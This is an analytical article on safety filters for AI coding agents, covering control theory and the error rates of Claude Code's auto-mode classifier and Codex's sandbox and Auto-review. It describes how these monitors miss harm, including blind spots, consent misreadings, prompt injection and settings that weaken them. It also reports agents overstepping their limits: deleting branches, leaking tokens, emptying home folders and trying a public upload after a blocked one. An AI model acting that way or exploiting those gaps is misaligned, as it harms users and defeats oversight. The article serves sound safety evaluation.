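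The system saved its first pilot in November 2014, during a steep strafing attack, and another less than two months later. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes the fourth confirmed rescue, during a training exercise in May 2016. By July 2018, more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving them, according to Kamlet's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018).

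Calculating the system's miss rate and precision would require not only the number of rescues but also the number of equipped jets that crashed anyway and the number of unnecessary recoveries. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot would almost certainly have died, but the first pilot the system saved was awake and pulled up at 7 g himself, harder than the automatic recovery.

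Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment that can fail. In January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16 whose pilot had reported a mission computer fault, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The jet didn't have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system needs data from that computer and couldn't have acted if the computer had failed.

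### The least-restrictive safety filter

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, the general form of this design is called a safety filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback that carries out the recovery, and a rule for switching between them. The least-restrictive safety filter passes the operator's command if a safe recovery would still be possible afterwards, and otherwise executes the recovery.

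To put this precisely, let ℓ(*s*) be the distance between a state *s* and failure, with a negative value once the system has failed. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the system would ever reach if, from then on, it did its best to avoid failure:

*V*(*s*) = max over all possible recoveries of [min over all future times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ)].

A recovery exists from state *s* if *V*(*s*) is zero or more; otherwise, failure is certain. The filter passes a command if it would lead to a state *s*′ with *V*(*s*′) ≥ 0, and overrides it if not. The first step of a successful recovery leads to another recoverable state, so a system that starts out recoverable stays that way. A more permissive filter would sooner or later pass a command that made failure certain.

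Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs *v*²/2*a* = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the cart covers another 2 m first, so the filter has to act 12 m from the wall. A driver who brakes gently at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m, and might begin 22 m away to stop 2 m short of the wall. The filter stays silent throughout, because the cart always has more room than a hard stop needs.

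An alarm set at 30 m would go off on every such approach. Even a better-designed warning would be a nuisance if it had to leave the driver time to react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the cart covers 15 m before it starts to brake hard, so the warning has to sound at 25 m, just before the driver would have braked anyway. A fixed distance can also be dangerous. At 20 m/s, the cart covers 4 m during the delay and needs another 40 m to stop, so an alarm at 30 m comes too late.

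These results assume that the filter's model is right. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the cart at only 2.5 m/s², the filter still waits until the cart is 12 m from the wall, and the cart hits it at about 7 m/s. A filter that acts earlier has more room for such errors, but it interrupts more often.

Auto GCAS differs from the ideal filter in two ways. It considers only one recovery, so it may act when a turn away from the mountain would still have worked. Its designers also ranked non-interference above preventing collisions, whereas the ideal filter puts safety first and then interferes as little as possible. The two rankings lead to the same behaviour if there is still time to recover when pilots stop seeing an intervention as a nuisance. If an aircraft recovers so slowly that it must start before then, the designer has to accept either more nuisance interventions or more crashes.

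### A safety filter for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues built such a filter for agents, called ReGuard. They trained a small language model in simulations, using the eventual consequences of its actions, to judge when recovery was about to become impossible and to choose how to recover.

In one simulation, an agent steered a vehicle past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead based on a written description of the scene. When ReGuard chose every action, the vehicle reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a comparison system that had the vehicle's exact position, and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training.

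As a monitor, ReGuard rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best recovery would have worked, but it accepted 44% of the actions after which its own recovery failed. So it interfered very little partly because it overestimated its ability to recover.

The researchers also used ReGuard to protect other language models steering a vehicle, and compared it with a classifier in the style of Llama Guard that stopped the vehicle if the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate because its simulations ended when it intervened, but its vehicles reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones. Adding a separately trained recovery didn't help much, because the classifier looked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late to steer away. The monitor therefore has to take into account how much time the recovery needs.

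In a test closer to ordinary software, the guardrail had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, but so did GPT-4o without any special training. Three smaller models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

In another driving test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver. The share of successful runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but ReGuard intervened in 62.1% of steps, which is far from silent. That rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a poor driver needs frequent help. The researchers supplied the correct steering action in advance, so the test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver and didn't show whether it could work out a recovery itself.

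Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and that each guardrail works for one fixed definition of safety. Such a simulator and such a definition are both difficult to provide for a coding agent.

### Where coding agents differ from aircraft

Auto GCAS can predict a crash because the terrain is fixed and the jet's path follows known physical laws, and almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. A guardrail for an AI agent can't assume what the user wants as easily, because a command such as `rm -rf data` may be a disaster for one user and exactly what another asked for. A simulator can predict which files the command will delete, but the guardrail still has to infer whether the user wants to keep them.

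A deletion also happens all at once, whereas a jet approaches the ground gradually. As the jet descends, pilots who are in control pull up, so a system that waits longer raises fewer false alarms. Files are intact until the delete command runs and gone immediately afterwards, so *V* can fall from positive to negative in one step. Waiting until the last moment may therefore reveal nothing more about what the user wants.

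Some harms do build up slowly enough for a filter like the cart's. Suppose an agent rents cloud servers for $60 an hour on a budget of $500, and shutting them down takes ten minutes. The servers will cost another $10 during the shutdown, so a guardrail can stay silent until the agent has spent $490. An alarm at $250 would interrupt every legitimate job that costs more than half the budget.

Unlike a jet in flight, a coding agent can usually stop. If a guardrail blocks a deletion, the files stay where they are. But blocking a command isn't always safe. An agent moving a company's database to a new system may have already switched off the old one when the guardrail blocks its next command, leaving the company's website offline. In that case the guardrail needs a way to finish the move or reverse it.

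Auto GCAS becomes inactive when something is wrong, which is also risky to copy. The terrain it protects against can't tamper with it, but an attacker who has planted instructions for an agent may try to break the check that would stop the attack. This strengthens the case for making security checks fail closed.

### Creating a recovery with backups

Developers can often give a coding agent the recovery it lacks. If the system takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the files at one moment, before the agent deletes a folder, someone can restore the folder afterwards. A least-restrictive filter could then allow the deletion, but it would have to stop the agent from deleting the snapshot as well. (A guardrail can also use a snapshot to try out a command before deciding.)

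Snapshots can extend the time available to intervene from a fraction of a second to hours. If the system keeps each snapshot for 24 hours and restoring one takes an hour, the user has 23 hours to notice a mistake. That is long enough for a person to decide whether to undo a deletion, so the system doesn't need to prompt before every one.

Being able to undo an action also raises the probability of harm at which the guardrail should block it. In the earlier example, a false block lost 2 minutes and a harmful action lost 1,000, so the threshold was 0.2%. If restoring a snapshot takes only 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. If one restoration in a hundred fails and the repair then takes the full 1,000 minutes, the average loss is about 15 minutes and the threshold is about 12%, still nearly 60 times the original.

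The calculation works only if the snapshot includes everything the command changes. A copy of the project folder won't restore a database on another server. The agent must also be unable to alter the snapshot, and someone has to notice the damage before the snapshot expires. Restoring an old snapshot may erase good work done since, which adds to the loss.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo sending a password to a stranger, and many emails and payments are just as hard to reverse. A guardrail has to stop these actions before the tool call runs, using whatever evidence it has by then.

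## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of the prompts

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, leaves this decision to a second language model, the classifier. When the agent proposes a command that could do damage, the classifier judges whether the user authorised it. If so, the command runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the agent receives a refusal and has to find another way to do its task.

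Anthropic designed auto mode to catch mistakes like those in its own incident log. Agents had deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations on a production database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent assumed was only for testing. The classifier may also stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because it evaluates the action regardless of why the agent took it.

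### Which actions reach the classifier

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the project's notes and clean up old branches. The agent starts by reading files and searching the code. Claude Code allows these calls immediately because a fixed list exempts tools that can't change anything. The user's own allow rules also apply at this point, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule that allows every `python` command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

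The agent then edits the notes. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without a check because users can review them through version control, which keeps a history of the project's files. However, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier checks edits to files that control git, the shell or Claude Code itself.

Finally, the agent proposes a shell command that deletes every remote branch whose name matches a pattern. Claude Code sends the command to the classifier, as it does with web requests, edits outside the project and calls to outside services. The classifier should block it, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

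Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force, and commands that match them skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through a destructive argument that its writer didn't anticipate. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but then even routine commands wait for its decision.

Claude Code still asks the user about a few actions, including any that match an ask rule. In a terminal, it also asks before deleting the home directory or the root of the file system. If the user doesn't answer that prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on.

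### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Claude Code also removes the results of earlier tool calls from the classifier's input, since an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can still detect that the agent is trying to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention.

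When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

A drawback of this design is that the classifier has no access to what the agent has found out. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs and picks `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether that job belongs to the user or a colleague, or whether it exists at all.

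Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes in a git repository, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or private destination. The classifier now reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions, as well.

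An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. Inside the subagent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and attaches a warning to its report if it finds a problem.

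### A fast filter followed by reasoning

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no in a single token. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer determines whether the action runs. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse nearly all the work the first did to process the transcript.

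Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | False blocks on real traffic (n = 10,000) | Misses on real overeager actions (n = 52) | Misses on synthetic data theft (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, the filter would flag about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions and the reasoning stage would clear about 810 of them, so the compute-heavy reasoning runs on only about one action in twelve. Reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the harmful actions that the filter caught. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, precision is only about 1% with the filter alone, compared with the 17% calculated earlier for both stages.

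The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

The false-block rate comes from a much larger sample, but all of it is from Anthropic's employees, and the classifier may rate other companies' work as riskier. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the false-block rate among the actions the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

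### How a loose remark becomes consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. In one example, the user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for review), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. The classifier identified the force-push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

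The written instructions are already strict. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the repo" hasn't authorised a force-push, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Even "you can force-push" isn't enough under the current documentation, because the user has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one.

Users can also forbid things in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the ban, even though its ordinary rules allow pushes. But Claude Code shortens the transcript when a session gets long, and the ban is lost if the message containing it is removed. A deny rule in the settings is more reliable because the software enforces it directly. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), the most common way to lose control of an agent is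 to mistake instructions for enforced controls like these.

In tests reported in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tool call when the instruction for it was in the user's message. This follows from the design, since auto mode is supposed to do what the user requests. It also means that the classifier offers little protection to users who clearly ask for something they will regret.

### Trusted places, block rules and exceptions

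Organisations can adapt the classifier through three settings written in ordinary prose. One, the environment setting, describes what the organisation trusts. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the repository that were configured when the session started. It treats everything else as external, so it may block an upload to the organisation's own cloud storage because the upload resembles data theft. According to Anthropic, listing the organisation's code-hosting accounts and main internal services prevents the most common false blocks.

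The March version had more than twenty block rules against actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review. Anthropic has since divided them into hard and soft rules. Nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a hard rule, and the built-in one forbids sending code or secrets outside. Soft rules don't apply when the user specifically requests the action or when a listed exception covers it, such as the one for installing packages that the project already declares.

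Changing one rule can prevent many false blocks. In March, the default rules blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, which many small teams make routinely. The current rules allow these pushes, but the classifier still checks their contents for secrets.

Making the filter more lenient reduces false blocks but increases misses, while better wording may reduce both. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this on 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the share of violations caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models Beno could compare, and reduced false alarms on 21 of them. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of 252 harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and real tool calls may be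 messier than synthetic ones.

The settings also make it easy to weaken the guardrail by accident. A user who writes a new list of soft rules has to include `"$defaults"` to keep the built-in ones. Without it, even a list with a single rule replaces all the built-in soft rules, including those against force-pushes and production deployments. The guardrail then interrupts less often, which the user might mistake for an improvement.

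### Deny and continue

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent that the action was refused and that it should look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do next.

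A false block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption. Before auto mode, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a hook that sent each action to a small model. Anthropic reports that the hook approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would wait for a person about 20 times. He stopped using the hook when auto mode came out.

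After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic intended the pause to stop a hijacked or overeager agent that keeps pushing for the same result. A misconfigured classifier can also trigger it, for example by blocking a harmless deployment script three times in a row.

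In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The March version ended the process when it reached the limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This saves more of the run but also gives a badly behaved agent more attempts.

The limit also helps explain why the reasoning stage is worthwhile. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would miss about one fewer harmful action than both stages together, saving roughly 1,040 minutes, but it would add about 809 false blocks. Reasoning therefore saves time overall only if a false block takes more than about 77 seconds to deal with, and a retry may well take less. But the fast filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so the agent would reach 20 blocks and need the user after about 235 of them, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of both stages.

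Anthropic's servers now review actions for many auto mode sessions, and if the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it. Users can therefore mistake a network fault for a strict guardrail, although the two produce different error messages.

### The test with ambiguous requests

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or it had too little information about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested those conditions that April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs in deploying and running software (DevOps): deleting old git branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might affect,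 and whether the system was low-impact or high-impact.

For each request, a fixed rule determined what the agent was allowed to touch. If the user asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. Any action that affected anything else counted as harmful, even if the damage would have been small.

The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were harmful:

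| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Project edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The 93 project edits, 36.8% of all the actions, never reached the classifier. The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, blocking 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones. Its blocks therefore barely distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones. In Anthropic's figures, by contrast, a harmful action was about 207 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one.

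Much of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 harmful actions had seemed wrong to someone, whereas Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, sometimes with names that differed by one letter. To tell `job-dev-4812-a` from `job-dev-4812-s`, the classifier would need to know who owned each job. That information appears in tool results, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input, so the test measures how well the classifier can identify the right target without it.

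The classifier seems to have relied partly on how broad a command looked. Auto mode missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad group, though Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains some of this trend. On high-impact systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Some of those false blocks were repeats, because agents often retried a blocked restart one service at a time.

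The unreviewed edits are partly a product of the simulation. Each project folder contained files such as `jobs.json` that represented the system's state. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the file instead, and the test counted the job as cancelled. On a real cluster, editing a local file would normally leave the job running. Unreviewed edits are more serious where project files do control real systems, for example when a company describes its servers in configuration files and applies changes automatically. Anthropic's current list of protected files wouldn't catch an edit to `jobs.json`.

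The share of harmful actions in a test affects precision but not the two error rates, so this test's 56% share, presumably far higher than in ordinary work, doesn't explain the gap.

The same agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once per mode, so the difference could be due to chance. They also tested only one agent model. Anthropic has since moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more context.

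The 17% and 81% figures are for different kinds of work, and a user who often gives vague orders on shared systems can expect results closer to 81%. Auto mode may make this worse, because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If the agent asked "Do you mean the remote branches too?", the classifier would not have to infer the answer.

### Hardening and the move to default

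Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the repository and rules for handling sensitive data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

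Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic doesn't report how the rate of false blocks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code from August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In March, Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip permission checks, for whom almost any working guardrail is an improvement. As the default, auto mode also replaces prompts for people who used to read them.

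Anthropic defended the change with its experiment on 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is about as damaging as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode did better at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

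Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, because auto-mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more chances to do harm. Publishing the number of flagged sessions in each mode would help to settle this.

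Anthropic also cites a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But without any safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, or fewer than one in 720, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode added. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. Harmful actions have got past auto mode in outside tests, including *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

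### What denials in 10% of sessions mean

The earlier figure of roughly 10% of sessions with a denial comes from the payroll company Gusto. It shows only that auto mode sometimes blocks actions, since false blocks alone could produce that rate in fairly short sessions. Anthropic, however, presents it as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

Gusto would need to know the guardrail's precision to tell whether it works. Suppose 100 sessions contain one denial each. At 17% precision, auto mode stopped 17 harmful actions and disrupted harmless work 83 times. At 90%, it stopped 90 harmful actions and disrupted harmless work 10 times. The share of sessions with a denial is the same in both cases. Whether the denials slowed legitimate tasks is a separate question that depends on how long the agents took to recover.

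An engineer at Gusto said that the classifier rarely intervened in his work, that its interventions made sense, and that the agent had drifted from what he had requested. His account is some evidence that the blocks were justified, but he is one satisfied user quoted in an article promoting the product. He still checks each tool call himself when he works on production systems.

Gusto could estimate precision by having engineers who know the systems judge a random sample of denials. A Claude Code hook can record the exact input of every denied call. If 17 of 100 sampled denials were right, a 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 11% to 26%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a guardrail that is usually wrong from one that is usually right. Gusto still couldn't estimate the miss rate from this sample, because it excludes the harmful actions that auto mode allowed.

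## Codex: no checks inside a sandbox, a reviewer at its edge

Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands, so it has many chances to block a harmless one. OpenAI's Codex reviews far fewer, because its sandbox limits the damage a command can do. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without review. The agent has to request permission for a command that needs to go beyond them, such as one that downloads a package. Since April 2026, a second agent called Auto-review can answer these requests in the user's place.

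### What the sandbox limits

Codex's default settings confine edits to the project folder, block the network, and let the agent read files almost anywhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that each setting is a compromise. Compilers and build tools depend on files from all over the computer, so restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary jobs, but the agent can also read files that contain passwords. Blocking the network keeps commands from uploading those passwords, but also from downloading software the project needs. Codex's own settings and git's hooks stay read-only even inside the project, because an agent that could edit them might loosen its own limits.

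The operating system enforces the limits. It starts each command with reduced permissions, and according to OpenAI, every program the command starts inherits them. So nobody has to work out in advance what a command will do. For example, the earlier `python3 setup.py` can't delete the user's photographs, whatever code it contains, because they are outside the project folder.

But a sandbox blocks a download the user asked for just as it blocks an attempted theft, so most projects need some exceptions. Users can also turn the sandbox off, which is riskier. 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені*, a Ukrainian news report from July 2026, describes cases in which Codex tried to set up a temporary folder and emptied the user's home folder by mistake. These users had given Codex full access and turned Auto-review off. An OpenAI manager called it an honest mistake by the model and said it was very rare. The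 default sandbox would normally have prevented most of the damage, since most of a home folder lies outside the project.

### Who answers a request

Codex needs approval for commands and file edits that go beyond the sandbox, for opening a new website in the browser, and for some calls to outside services. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sending these requests to the reviewer does not change the sandbox. Users can also tell Codex never to ask for approval. The reviewer then has nothing to review, and Codex must stay within the sandbox's limits.

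Auto-review is a Codex agent that only decides whether a particular action should cross the boundary. It considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. It should block actions that send private data to untrusted places, search for login details, weaken security or permanently destroy something, but it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues give the decision to a separate agent because the main one is trained to finish the user's task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle.

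The reviewer reads more than Claude Code's classifier. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the earlier "cancel my job" example, it could read the list of running jobs and, if the list names their owners, find out whether the job is the user's. Reading more can also expose the reviewer to instructions an attacker has planted in a file. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated systems brought in to attack Auto-review misled it into approving commands, but they don't describe how.

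Reviews also use computing time. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked why Auto-review ran so many turns and whether they counted towards paid usage. This is only one complaint, but a guardrail can add to the user's bill even when it doesn't interrupt them.

### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

To illustrate how Auto-review works in practice, Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use:

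| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

With Auto-review, only three of the 720 requests interrupted users, who would otherwise have had to answer all of them. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which fits OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

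That claim leaves out the sandbox's contribution. A prompt before every action would interrupt the user 10,000 times. The sandbox cuts this to 720, a factor of about 14. The reviewer cuts it to seven, a further factor of about 103, and the agent's ability to recover from denials cuts it to three. OpenAI's factor of 200 covers the last two steps, so it would be about half as large if the agent had to stop after every denial.

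OpenAI warns that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings the company has carefully adjusted for its own engineers. The agent can write to their usual development folders and connect to expected websites without asking, and it can run a few read-only commands outside the sandbox. A company that used the sandbox without these changes would probably have more requests. The saving is smaller for users who have already written broad allow rules, since they weren't answering all 720 prompts before.

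The sandbox can also improve the reviewer's precision. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and that all 10 need to cross the boundary. They make up 0.1% of all actions but 1.4% of the requests the reviewer gets. A reviewer with the error rates of Claude Code's classifier would make about three false blocks instead of 40, and its precision would be about 75% instead of 17%. This estimate is optimistic because harmless requests to leave the sandbox probably look riskier than harmless actions in general, so the reviewer may block more of them. It also assumes that no harm happens inside the sandbox. If five of the harmful actions stay inside, the reviewer's precision is still about 59%, but the guardrail as a whole misses about six of the 10.

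### What a 99% approval rate measures

In a sample of OpenAI's internal work from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests. Including actions that stayed in the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Auto-review rarely blocked an action, but these rates don't measure whether its decisions were right, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

Suppose that five of the 720 requests in the snapshot were harmful. Two very different reviewers could produce the same approval rate:

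| | Good reviewer | Useless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests denied | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless requests denied | 2 | 7 |
| Harmless requests approved | 713 | 708 |
| Approval rate | 99.0% | 99.0% |

OpenAI measured the 99.1% on requests that users had approved, so the figure is how often Auto-review agreed with them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If OpenAI's users were similarly inattentive, Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%, and it may have repeated users' mistakes in some of the requests it approved.

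A denial rate gives an estimate of precision only together with a base rate. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *d* the share of requests denied, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / *d*.

In the snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of every 720 requests, so *d* is just under 1%. Suppose the reviewer catches 90.3% of harmful requests, as it did in one of OpenAI's tests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the reviewer's denials are right. For half of them to be right, about one request in 186 would have to be harmful.

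A falling approval rate can be a good sign. When many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to fix the sandbox boundary first instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. If a project's build writes to a scratch folder outside the project, the user can add that folder to the sandbox. Suppose this removes 300 of the 720 requests, all harmless. The reviewer then approves 413 of the remaining 420, or 98.3%, down from 99.0%. It still denies the same seven requests, and the agent waits for 300 fewer reviews.

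### The safety tests

OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many Auto-review catches, so Trębacz and colleagues tested it on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as moving data where the user hadn't intended, weakening security or doing something irreversible. When prompt injection led the agent to try to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data, Auto-review denied 99.3% of the actions.

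The second figure leaves out destructive deletions and tampering with data, and including them lowers the rate to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to stop, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, since a reviewer that stops every trivial deletion would be a nuisance. But people who recheck only a system's misses will excuse some of them, and they have no similar reason to question its successes.

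Auto-review caught 96.1% of the runs on the hard version of the MonitoringBench test. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching every harmful action. For example, a reviewer with an independent 48% chance of catching each of five harmful steps in a run would catch at least one of them 96% of the time, possibly after the damage is done.

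The tests show that Auto-review can distinguish obvious danger from ordinary work. It was about 100 times as likely to deny a synthetic overeager action as a request that a user had approved (90.3% against 0.9%). But ordinary requests are easy to tell from dangerous ones because they differ in many ways. Claude Code's classifier had an even higher ratio in Anthropic's figures, yet it did badly when Ji and colleagues gave it permitted and forbidden targets with nearly identical names. Unlike that classifier, Auto-review reads tool results, but it would take a similar test to find out how much they help.

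These results describe Auto-review in April 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI has since extended Auto-review beyond ordinary coding sessions. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes combining it with the sandbox for agents that keep running, and the menu of OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* lists automatic review as part of the Agents API, a service for building other agents. The April error rates may not apply to these agents, whose work can be very different.

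### After a denial

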